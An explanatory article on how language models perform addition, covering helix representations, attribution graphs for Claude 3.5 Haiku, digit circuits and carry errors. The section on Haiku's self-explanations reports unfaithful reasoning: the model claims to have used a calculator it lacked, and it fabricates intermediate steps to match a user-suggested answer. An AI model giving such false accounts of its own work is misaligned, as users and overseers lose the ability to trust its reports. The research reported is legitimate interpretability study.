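The matrix C is the same for every number and turns the nine values into a vector of the model's full width. Each cosine-sine pair gives a point that goes around a circle once each time a increases by the period. A straight line combined with one circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a "generalized helix". They chose the period of 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10. One of the nine terms, sin(2πa/2), is redundant because it is zero for every whole number a.

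### Adding 36 and 59 as angles

A number's last digit sets its position on the circle with period 10, and each step of one covers 36°. The number 36 ends in 6, so it sits at 6 × 36° = 216°, and 59 sits at 9 × 36° = 324°. The two angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. Numbers ending in 5 sit at 180°, so the sum ends in 5. This is the "Clock" algorithm, which works like adding hours on a clock face. The other parts of the helix determine the rest of the answer.

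| Part of the helix | What it tracks | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | Odd or even | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| Period 5 | Remainder after dividing by 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | Last digit | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | Ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | Last two digits | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Ends in 95 |
| Linear term | Overall size | 36 | 59 | 95 | Close to 95 |

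All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 sit at the same point on every circle and differ only in the linear term. Feucht and colleagues saw a similar ambiguity in Llama 3.1 8B when they copied activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt. August is the eighth month, so the sum is 14, but the copied activations raised the probability of both 14 and 114.

The linear term could in principle compute the sum alone, but it would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line closely to GPT-J's number vectors (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right. The period-100 circle also requires high precision, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart. They are 36° apart on the period-10 circle and 180° apart on the period-2 circle, so with those circles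 a small error in the vector is much less likely to turn 95 into 94.

The model stores cosines and sines, though, and adding two angles in that form takes more than adding the stored values. The standard identities are

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 216° and 324°, the cosine of the sum is (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59) = −1 and the sine is 0, which puts the result at 180°. Every term multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other. Most steps in a transformer add values together, so anyone claiming that a model rotates its number vectors needs to explain where these products come from.

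### Earlier evidence from toy models and fine-tuning

Researchers first described this kind of addition in very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network placed numbers on circles and relied on five frequencies. It scored each possible answer c with a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) terms, where w sets the frequency. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies hurt the network's performance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

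The table applies the same scoring rule to the four periods of the helix to show how several circles would pick out 95. It weights the circles equally for simplicity and omits the linear term.

| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 45 or 145 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2.00 |
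| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The wrong answers that come closest to being chosen are off by exactly 10, and this is also GPT-J's most common kind of mistake. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the low answers came from a failure to carry, but these answers were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. They suspect that the errors arise in the step that turns the stored sum into logits. The errors are weak evidence for rotation, because any method that handles the last digit separately would tend to make mistakes in the tens rather than in the last digit.

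Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, moved from toy networks to a pretrained language model, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights). They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it got 99.7% right, then filtered waves out of its layers' outputs. Removing the slow waves (periods longer than about 10) from the MLP outputs cut accuracy to 36%, and the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 while keeping the last digit right. Removing the fast waves from the attention outputs cut accuracy to 78%, and the answers were off by less than 6. So the slow waves carry the rough size of the answer and the fast ones its exact value.

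These Fourier features came from pretraining. When the same network was trained from random weights on addition alone, it developed none and reached 94.4% accuracy. GPT-2 small reached 54% from random weights, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it the number vectors of a pretrained model and kept them fixed.

### Fitting the helix and patching it in

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted C by linear regression at each layer and then tested the fit by patching. For 36 + 59, for example, they ran GPT-J on 12 + 59, replaced the vector at the position of 12 with the helix's reconstruction of the vector for 36, and measured how much the logit of 95 rose. Averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, patching in the real vector at the best layer raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, and patching in the helix's reconstruction raised it by 7.21.

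Of the other nine-term summaries compared with the helix, a polynomial reached only 3.09, and principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most, reached 6.13. PCA is the stronger baseline because no other linear summary of the same size preserves more of the vectors' variation. The helix preserves less of that variation but more of what GPT-J uses to add. The circles without the linear term reached 6.83, so most of the effect comes from the periodic part.

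Two checks make overfitting unlikely. The helix still beat PCA on numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix's directions from the vector hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the information in these circles for two-digit addition.

### The layers that build and read the answer

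At the equals sign, a helix for the sum, helix(a + b), also describes GPT-J's vectors well. In some layers its nine terms work better in patching than 27 principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how the sum gets there through the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the equals sign.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.
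3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logits of the answer.

Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for about 84% of the heads' total effect. Eleven of them carry the two numbers, five write the sum towards the output, and four do some of both.

Two measurements support the split between MLPs that build helix(a + b) and MLPs that read it. In layers 14 to 18, helix(a + b) accounts for an increasing share of the MLP outputs, and most of these MLPs' effect on the answer passes through later components. From layer 19 on, the helix describes the outputs less well, and more of the effect goes directly to the logits.

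The inputs of single neurons show the same change. About 4,600 neurons, 1% of the total, are enough for GPT-J to solve 80% of the sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each neuron's input with linear and cosine terms in a, b and a + b. In layers 14 to 18, the inputs depend mainly on the two separate numbers, and in later layers mainly on their sum. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas kept roughly 75% of the performance.

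### Whether the model rotates anything

A good fit to helix(a + b) shows how the model stores the answer, not how the model computed it. The helix for 95 is the same whether the model rotated two vectors, applied many small rules or looked up 36 + 59 in a table. Kantamneni and Tegmark nevertheless treat the fit as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm, because building the answer helix is its central step. The evidence doesn't establish this for Pythia and Llama, where they did not trace the individual components. The GPT-J results are stronger because they locate the layers where two separate helices become one, but Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know exactly how those layers combine them. They suspect that the layers use the trigonometric identities, but they were unable to isolate these in the model.

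Networks can represent their inputs and outputs on the same circles but add by a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found this in small networks trained to add and take the remainder after dividing by 59. Some networks used the Clock algorithm, which multiplies the two points' coordinates, while others used a "Pizza" algorithm, which averages the points. On the period-10 circle, 36 and 59 are at 216° and 324°, and their average lies inside the circle in the direction of 270°. Doubling that angle gives 540°, or 180°, so the Pizza algorithm also finds that the sum ends in 5.

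A Pizza network is less confident when two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. A Clock network's confidence doesn't depend on how far apart the numbers are. In a network whose attention Zhong and colleagues had fixed in place, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits for a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not run this test on GPT-J.

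Even the Pizza description didn't explain how the MLP doubles an angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found that each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the sum of these areas approximates an integral.

Feucht and colleagues have looked most closely at the missing step in a large model. Llama 3.1 8B has gated MLPs, in which every neuron computes two values from its input and multiplies them, so the model can form the products that rotation needs. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 compute one of these values from each number. One of them responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Each neuron adds an arrow of fixed direction to a circle, and the arrows for one period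 add up to one that points at the answer.

This is good evidence that Llama computes the sum separately for each period, but many neurons seem to contribute to each angle, rather than one vector rotating. The mechanism is also less clear for plain sums such as "36 + 59 =", where both values in all 28 neurons depend on both numbers. When Feucht and colleagues set the angles in layer 18 to those of a different sum, the model's answers moved to that sum, but only after they made the signal ten times stronger than normal. They take this as a sign that other information also affects the answer.

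### Where the helix fits worse

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching test in GPT-J on five other tasks. Each number is the amount by which a patch raised the logit of the right answer at the best layer.

| Task | Real vector | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| Is a odd or even? | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| a ÷ 5, whole part only | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
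| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation. The equation only requires the model to repeat a, so GPT-J's number vectors must contain something useful that the nine terms leave out. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), however, describes a periodic code in another model, which was trained to multiply and arranges the ten digits in two pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd.

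The helix for the sum fits worst in Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model's gated MLPs may let it add in other ways, perhaps alongside the Clock algorithm. They also expect models that read numbers digit by digit, such as Gemma 2 9B, to need extra steps to combine the digits.

Finding periodic waves in another model's number vectors would not show that the model adds by rotation. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from the LSTM's number vectors.

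Interventions also give different results in different models. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), researchers set the periodic part of the vector to a chosen value. In Llama 3.1 8B, that value became the top prediction in 52% of cases. In Gemma 4 12B, it did so in about 5%, close to chance, at every layer and position tested. The researchers also searched each model for the directions that control its numerical answer. In Llama, changing the 11 directions closest to the periodic pattern produced about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma, changing the corresponding 11 produced about 23%, changing the other 11 produced about 7%, and only changing all 22 together produced the full effect.

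## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that trace computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model it had released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and uses 36 + 59 as one of its examples. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to a range of behaviours and also examines the addition features in other kinds of text.

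Nikankin and colleagues labelled neurons in the model they studied, and Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula they had chosen in advance. The Anthropic researchers instead trained a second network to find the units of Haiku's computation, then mapped how those units affect one another on a single prompt.

### Replacing the MLPs with learned features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, possibly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP using units that are easier to interpret. It receives the same input and has to produce the same output, but it has many more units, called features, and a penalty during training keeps almost all of them at zero on any given token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a way to trace circuits through transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues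 built on it with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one:

features at layer k = J(Eₖ × residual stream at layer k)

imitated MLP output at layer m = D₁ₘ × features at layer 1 + … + Dₘₘ × features at layer m

E and D are learned matrices, and J sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Training reduces the sum of two terms: the squared difference between the imitated and real MLP outputs, and the penalty for active features.

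The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses a substantial part of what the MLPs do. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced the MLPs in a smaller 18-layer research model with a transcoder. The altered model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts, although the prompts excluded the easiest cases.

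### Building a graph for one prompt

Because the imitation is imperfect, the researchers correct it separately for each prompt they study.

1. They run Haiku on the prompt and record its attention weights, the active features, and the gap between each real MLP output and its imitation.
2. They add those gaps back in as fixed quantities called error nodes. On this prompt, the corrected model now has exactly the same activations and output as Haiku.
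3. They freeze the attention weights and the rescaling between layers. A feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes.
4. They draw an edge for each contribution. Its strength is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight that connects it to the later one.
5. They remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer, counting indirect routes as well as direct ones. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.
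6. They group features with similar roles by hand and give each group a label.

The result is an attribution graph. Suppose that a feature receives 2.0 from features for a number ending in 6, 2.5 from features for a number ending in 9, and −1.0 from an error node. Its input is 3.5. If its threshold is 3, it switches on, but it would stay off if either number ended in a different digit. (These figures are invented.)

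The corrected model is built to match Haiku in step 2, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in Haiku itself.

### Two routes to 95

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Haiku correctly answers all 10,000 prompts of this form with numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could plot each feature's activation for every pair of numbers, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons.

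The graph has two main routes from the numbers to the answer, and a third of intermediate precision.

| Route | Features for the two numbers | Features that combine them | Features for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Near 30; near 59 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | Ends in 5 |

Neither route determines the answer alone. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Both routes feed into features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit of the answer.

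The features in the middle column are called lookup features, because each works like one entry in an addition table. They help to show how a model combines two numbers, which the neuron labels left open. Ameisen and colleagues show why a model with ordinary neurons needs a step like this. Such a neuron adds up its inputs and responds if the total is high enough. Write p(a) for what the first number contributes and q(b) for what the second contributes. A neuron that detects a sum of 5 has to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

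[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The neuron would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. So a general detector for a sum cannot read the two numbers directly. It needs an earlier step that recognises particular combinations. (The gated neurons in Llama 3.1 8B multiply two values, so they escape this constraint.)

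The weights between features, which stay the same on every prompt, fit this two-step account. Ameisen and colleagues found that features promoting numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. They call the arrangement a "graph of heuristics", in contrast to the "bag" of Nikankin and colleagues. The individual rules are similar, but in the graph they build on one another in a definite order.

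### Suppressing one route at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of one group of features at a time and let Haiku finish the sum.

| Features reversed | What happened |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The last-digit route weakened, the rough-size route stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | Haiku answered 91 |
| First number near 30, or second near 59 | The rough-size route weakened and the last-digit route did not |
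| Lookup feature for 6 + 9 | Probability spread over a range of about five numbers |
| Sum ends in 95 | Probability spread over a wider range |

The experiment is good evidence that Haiku handles rough size and last digit separately, but weaker evidence of what happens within each route. The answer 98 has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should have produced the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91 instead of 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into matches like the one for 98.

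Some of these effects were also to be expected. An edge in the graph measures the direct effect of one feature on another, and the researchers kept attention frozen during the interventions, so reversing a feature almost automatically weakens the features it feeds. The effects on features further downstream and on the answer are better tests, but they are still fairly coarse, because the researchers changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest.

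### The same features in tables and citations

To test whether lookup features respond only to prompts that look like sums, Lindsey and colleagues examined ordinary documents in which the feature for 6 + 9 was active. They found it active in places with no plus sign, where there was still a reason to add 6 and 9.

In one table of astronomical measurements, an observation began at minute 6. Earlier observations had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, and Haiku predicted that this one would end at minute 45. In a business table, costs rose by $8,970 a row, and the feature was active where the entry after $26,880 began with 35.

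The most surprising case was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year of publication. The graph contained features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0, along with five features that also appeared in the arithmetic graphs. If volume 1 appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, which is the year Haiku predicted.

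Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the lookup feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is much stronger evidence than the feature merely being active, because the hypothesis predicts that specific wrong answer. However, the result comes from a single citation, and the graphs don't show how Haiku detects that a citation calls for addition or how it selects the numbers to add.

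Haiku can also use a sum within a longer calculation. It correctly completes the code fragment "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, although the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9. Other features respond to the type of expression, and when these are active, the 4 + 5 features also feed a later step that treats 9 as an intermediate result.

### Haiku's explanation of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. Haiku had described the method taught in schools, but the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole sum in place of the carry.

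Haiku's explanation partly matches the circuit, since both use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The graph is also incomplete, so the absence of a carrying feature does not prove that Haiku never carries. But the interventions strengthen the evidence for a mismatch, because they show that the rough-size route, which the explanation omits, affects the answer.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) suggests that a model learns to do addition and to explain it from different parts of the training signal. It learns to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but it has to learn to produce the right answer without being shown how to do so internally. If so, an explanation can be fluent and mathematically correct without containing any information about how the model computed the answer.

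Haiku gave this explanation after its answer. When a model writes out its working first, the written steps can become part of the computation, and Lindsey and colleagues found both faithful and unfaithful examples. Asked for the square root of 0.64, Haiku wrote that it would take the square root of 64, and the graph showed it doing so. Given a problem involving cos(23423), which it could not work out, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it did not have one. In another version, the user suggested the final answer was 4. The next step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, so Haiku divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku changed its working to reach the new one, but in the square root problem it kept finding the correct value.

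More recently, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models have any real access to their internal states. To count as introspection under its criteria, a self-report must be accurate and must depend causally on the state it describes, through a route inside the model rather than through text the model has already written. Haiku's account of carrying is inaccurate, so it does not qualify. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a known concept to several Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the layer and strength that worked best.

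Other evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a model trained to predict its own behaviour that did so better than a second model trained on the same behavioural data. It also reports that models' judgments about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models learn to describe their decisions accurately much later in training than they learn to make them. Self-reports can therefore contain some information about a model's internal states, but a plausible account of how a model did a sum still needs to be checked against the computation.

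### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. This matters little for 36 + 59, where most of the interesting computation happens after the numbers reach the equals sign, but in other cases the graph leaves out the main step. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered B because of features active on option B, but not how it had identified that option as the right one. A later extension by the research group OpenMOSS adds interpretable units for attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs, now supports this extension for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B.

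Error nodes cause a different problem because they influence later features but nothing in the graph leads into them, so influence can't be traced back any further. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find out what triggered Haiku's refusal. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. This score is roughly the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back to the input tokens instead of to error nodes.

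The transcoder may also reach the right output by a different path from the model. Because its features can write to many layers at once, it can merge several steps into one. Ameisen and colleagues saw this in the 18-layer model on a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features and showed the features for the city and the country reinforcing each other. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer and no longer showed the reinforcement. The simpler graph is easier to read but may be less accurate.

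Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successful cases. Even in those cases, the graphs capture a small part of the computation. Anthropic says that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Labelling features is difficult even for arithmetic. The researchers thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5, until they plotted all 10,000 sums and saw that it was a lookup feature for 6 + 9. They can't check labels this way for less orderly subjects, such as harmful requests, because there is no complete set of inputs to plot.

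### Checking the method on a known circuit

One way to judge attribution graphs is to apply them where other methods have already found a mechanism. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible completion is a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years.

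Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, built a graph for the 1711 prompt, and selected the features that most influenced the ten most likely answers. It then measured how each feature changed the logits of possible end years as the starting year varied.

The graph led to features that favour later years, without the laborious experiments of the original study. However, the features' behaviour only loosely matched that of the known neurons. The feature that most influenced the answer 18 promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another affected the logits only when the starting year was 11. A third favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire also found a feature that promoted even numbers after odd starting years and was active in phrases such as "pros and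 cons".

Part of the mismatch may arise because Goodfire chose features using a single prompt, whereas Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined many prompts. Goodfire also measured each feature's effect on the logits in isolation, using a technique designed for ordinary neurons. So the replication supports using attribution graphs to find relevant components, but it is weaker evidence that they describe the general rule.

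In a joint review by researchers from several organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare an attribution graph to a record of one run of a program, which shows how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. The review also notes that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three open models represent numbers on a helix, while attribution graphs of the same task show separate lookup features. Transcoders are trained to use few active features, not to preserve shapes, so they may split a smooth circle into many narrow features that look like entries in a lookup table.

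The two accounts may describe the same computation. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their rough-size and last-digit features resemble low- and high-precision versions of the Clock algorithm, although some important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a periodic description. The interventions on Haiku can't show which account is right, because suppressing the feature for 6 + 9 would disturb the last digit whether that feature was a table entry or one segment of a circle. Feucht and colleagues came closer to separating the two by setting the angles directly in Llama 3.1 8B.

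## Separate circuits for each digit, and why carrying goes wrong

Haiku works out the last digit of a sum separately from the sum's rough size. *Modular Arithmetic* proposes that models compute every digit separately, with one group of MLP neurons for the units, one for the tens and one for the hundreds. This is most surprising in a model like Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for 578 and so must produce all three digits at once.

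The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all treat a three-digit number as one token, and Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. Each model solved at least 98.5% of the simple additions and subtractions in the study.

### Selecting neurons by column

To find candidate neurons, the researchers gave each model 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, with one solved example before each. None of these problems involved a carry. The researchers then grouped the problems by the two digits in one column. For the units column, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 go in the same group, because both require 7 + 1. Each neuron received a Fisher score for each column:

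F = spread of the group averages around the overall average / spread of the activations within the groups

Both spreads are sums of squared differences. Suppose a neuron has activations of 2 and 3 on two problems with 7 + 1 in the units column, and 1 and 2 on two problems with 4 + 2. The group averages are 2.5 and 1.5, and the overall average is 2. Each problem adds 0.25 to the top of the fraction and 0.25 to the bottom, so the score is 1.0. A neuron whose activation didn't depend on the units column would have similar averages in every group and a score near zero.

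Neurons that scored above a threshold formed the circuit for that column. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and reported results for each circuit at its best threshold, which probably makes them look a little better than they would with a threshold fixed in advance.

In Llama 3 8B, the three addition circuits together include about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer, while Nikankin and colleagues kept only 1.5%. But the circuits for different columns are largely distinct, sharing under 2% of their neurons at thresholds of 0.7 or more. A high Fisher score shows only that a neuron's activation varies with a column, so the case for digit circuits depends on interventions.

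### Changing one digit of the answer

In the paper's main example, the model receives 347 + 231, which equals 578. The researchers overwrite the activations of the units circuit with those from 261 + 512, which equals 773. If the circuit controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573.

They ran this test on 200 pairs of problems for each setting, again without carries. The table shows how often the model's answer to an addition problem changed to exactly the intended one.

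| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

For subtraction, the figures ranged from 7.5% for the tens in Llama 3 70B to 64% for the units in OLMo 2 7B.

The hundreds circuit gives the cleanest result in Llama 3 8B. Swapping it raised the probability of the intended answer from 0.2% to 45.8%, and no other mixture of digits from the two problems gained much more than 5 percentage points. The units circuit is less selective. Swapping it raised the intended answer by 31 points, but it also raised the answer with both units and tens from the other problem by 11. The original answer lost 79 points, about 30 of which went to outputs that were not a mixture of the two answers. These neurons strongly influence particular digits, but replacing them also disrupts the calculation.

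Gemma 2 9B shows a different pattern because its first step only has to produce the hundreds digit. At that step, the hundreds circuit takes up 70–90% of the neurons in an average layer. A large tens circuit appears in only four layers, and no neuron passes the threshold for the units. The researchers suggest that the tens circuit may help the model determine whether a carry will reach the hundreds.

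The researchers also tested whether the digit circuits in Llama 3 8B handle carries. They ran 347 + 231 but replaced the units circuit's activations with those from 347 + 415, where the units add up to 12. If the circuit also passed on the carry, the answer would change from 578 to 582. Most of the added probability went to 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. The tens circuit behaved the same way. They conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries.

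### When carries become readable

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) looked for carries and other parts of the calculation in Llama 3 8B Instruct by training linear probes on each of its 32 layers, at the last position before the answer.

| Information | Where it becomes readable |
|---|---|
| Form of the sum (larger number first, smaller number first, or two equal numbers) | Nearly 100% accuracy by layer 14, even on four-digit numbers |
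| Whether each column produces a carry | Accuracy rises from layer 14 and is nearly 100% by layer 19 |
| The sum, out of ten neighbouring values such as 500 to 509 | Accuracy rises sharply around layer 16 and is nearly 100% from layer 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | High, stable accuracy after layer 28 |
| The answer token, using the logit lens | First ranked top somewhere between layers 23 and 31 |

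Yan describes these results as four stages: recognising the form of the sum, computing carries and the total, representing the digits of the result, and preparing the output. The second stage overlaps with layers 15 to 24, where *Modular Arithmetic* places the digit circuits.

The evidence for a separate third stage is weak. The sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so a probe that tells them apart at layer 19 is already reading that digit. Yan also had 400 examples of each sum but only 1,000 problems in total for the digit probes, so the digits may appear later partly because their probes had less training data. Carries and sums become readable at about the same depth, so the probes don't show that the model works out the carries first and uses them to get the sum. Yan acknowledges that the probes don't show that the model uses this information at all.

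### Looking one column ahead

People usually add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A model that writes one digit at a time has to start from the left. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that such models estimate each carry by looking only one column to the right.

In 147 + 255 = 402, the hundreds digits add up to 3, so the model should write 4 if the tens produce a carry and 3 if they don't. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do, and a model that uses only the tens digits can't determine which answer is right. When adding two numbers, 9 is the only column sum that causes this problem, because 8 or less never produces a carry and 10 or more always does.

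The errors of Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B fit this account. Both models struggled with the first digit when the tens added up to 9, whether the units produced a carry (246 + 155 = 401) or not (256 + 142 = 398). While the models were producing the hundreds digit, probes correctly identified the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model that uses this method and guesses when the column sum is 9 should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. But they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so the expected accuracy is closer to 95%. Without a solved example, Mistral reached 94.6% and Gemma 97.1%. Mistral's result still fits the account well, but Gemma seems to do somewhat better than guessing would allow.

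Larger models have made similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including the 2025 models Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. One common mistake was a "close carry" error, in which the model carried from a column that totalled 9 or failed to carry from one that totalled 10. Another was misalignment, in which the model added the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. Together, these explained 88% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% by GPT-5 and 92% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Close carries were the main problem for Claude, and misalignment was the main problem for the other two.

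Close-carry errors looked largely independent, so a model that fails at each close carry with probability p should handle n of them correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15 close carries, so a model with a 1% failure rate at each would have an 86% chance of making no close-carry errors. The formula matched Gemma 3 27B's results especially well, though several models made fewer errors at the last close carry than it predicts.

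### The carry as a noisy estimate

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain carry errors differently. They propose that a model takes account of all the columns to the right, but imprecisely. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes one digit per token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so no error could result from an earlier one.

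Their account distinguishes a column's raw sum, the carry from the column to its right, and the digit the model writes. Adding the carry to the raw sum gives a total whose last digit is the correct digit. The table shows the steps for 478 + 256 + 389 = 1123.

| Column | Raw sum | Carry potential | Incoming carry | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 6 + 9 = 23 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 3 |
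| Tens | 7 + 5 + 8 = 20 | 2.3 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 2.23 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Thousands | 0 | 1.123 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the model reads the carry into the tens column as 1 instead of 2, that column totals 21 and the answer becomes 1113. The tens column still passes a carry of 2 to the hundreds, so only one digit is wrong.

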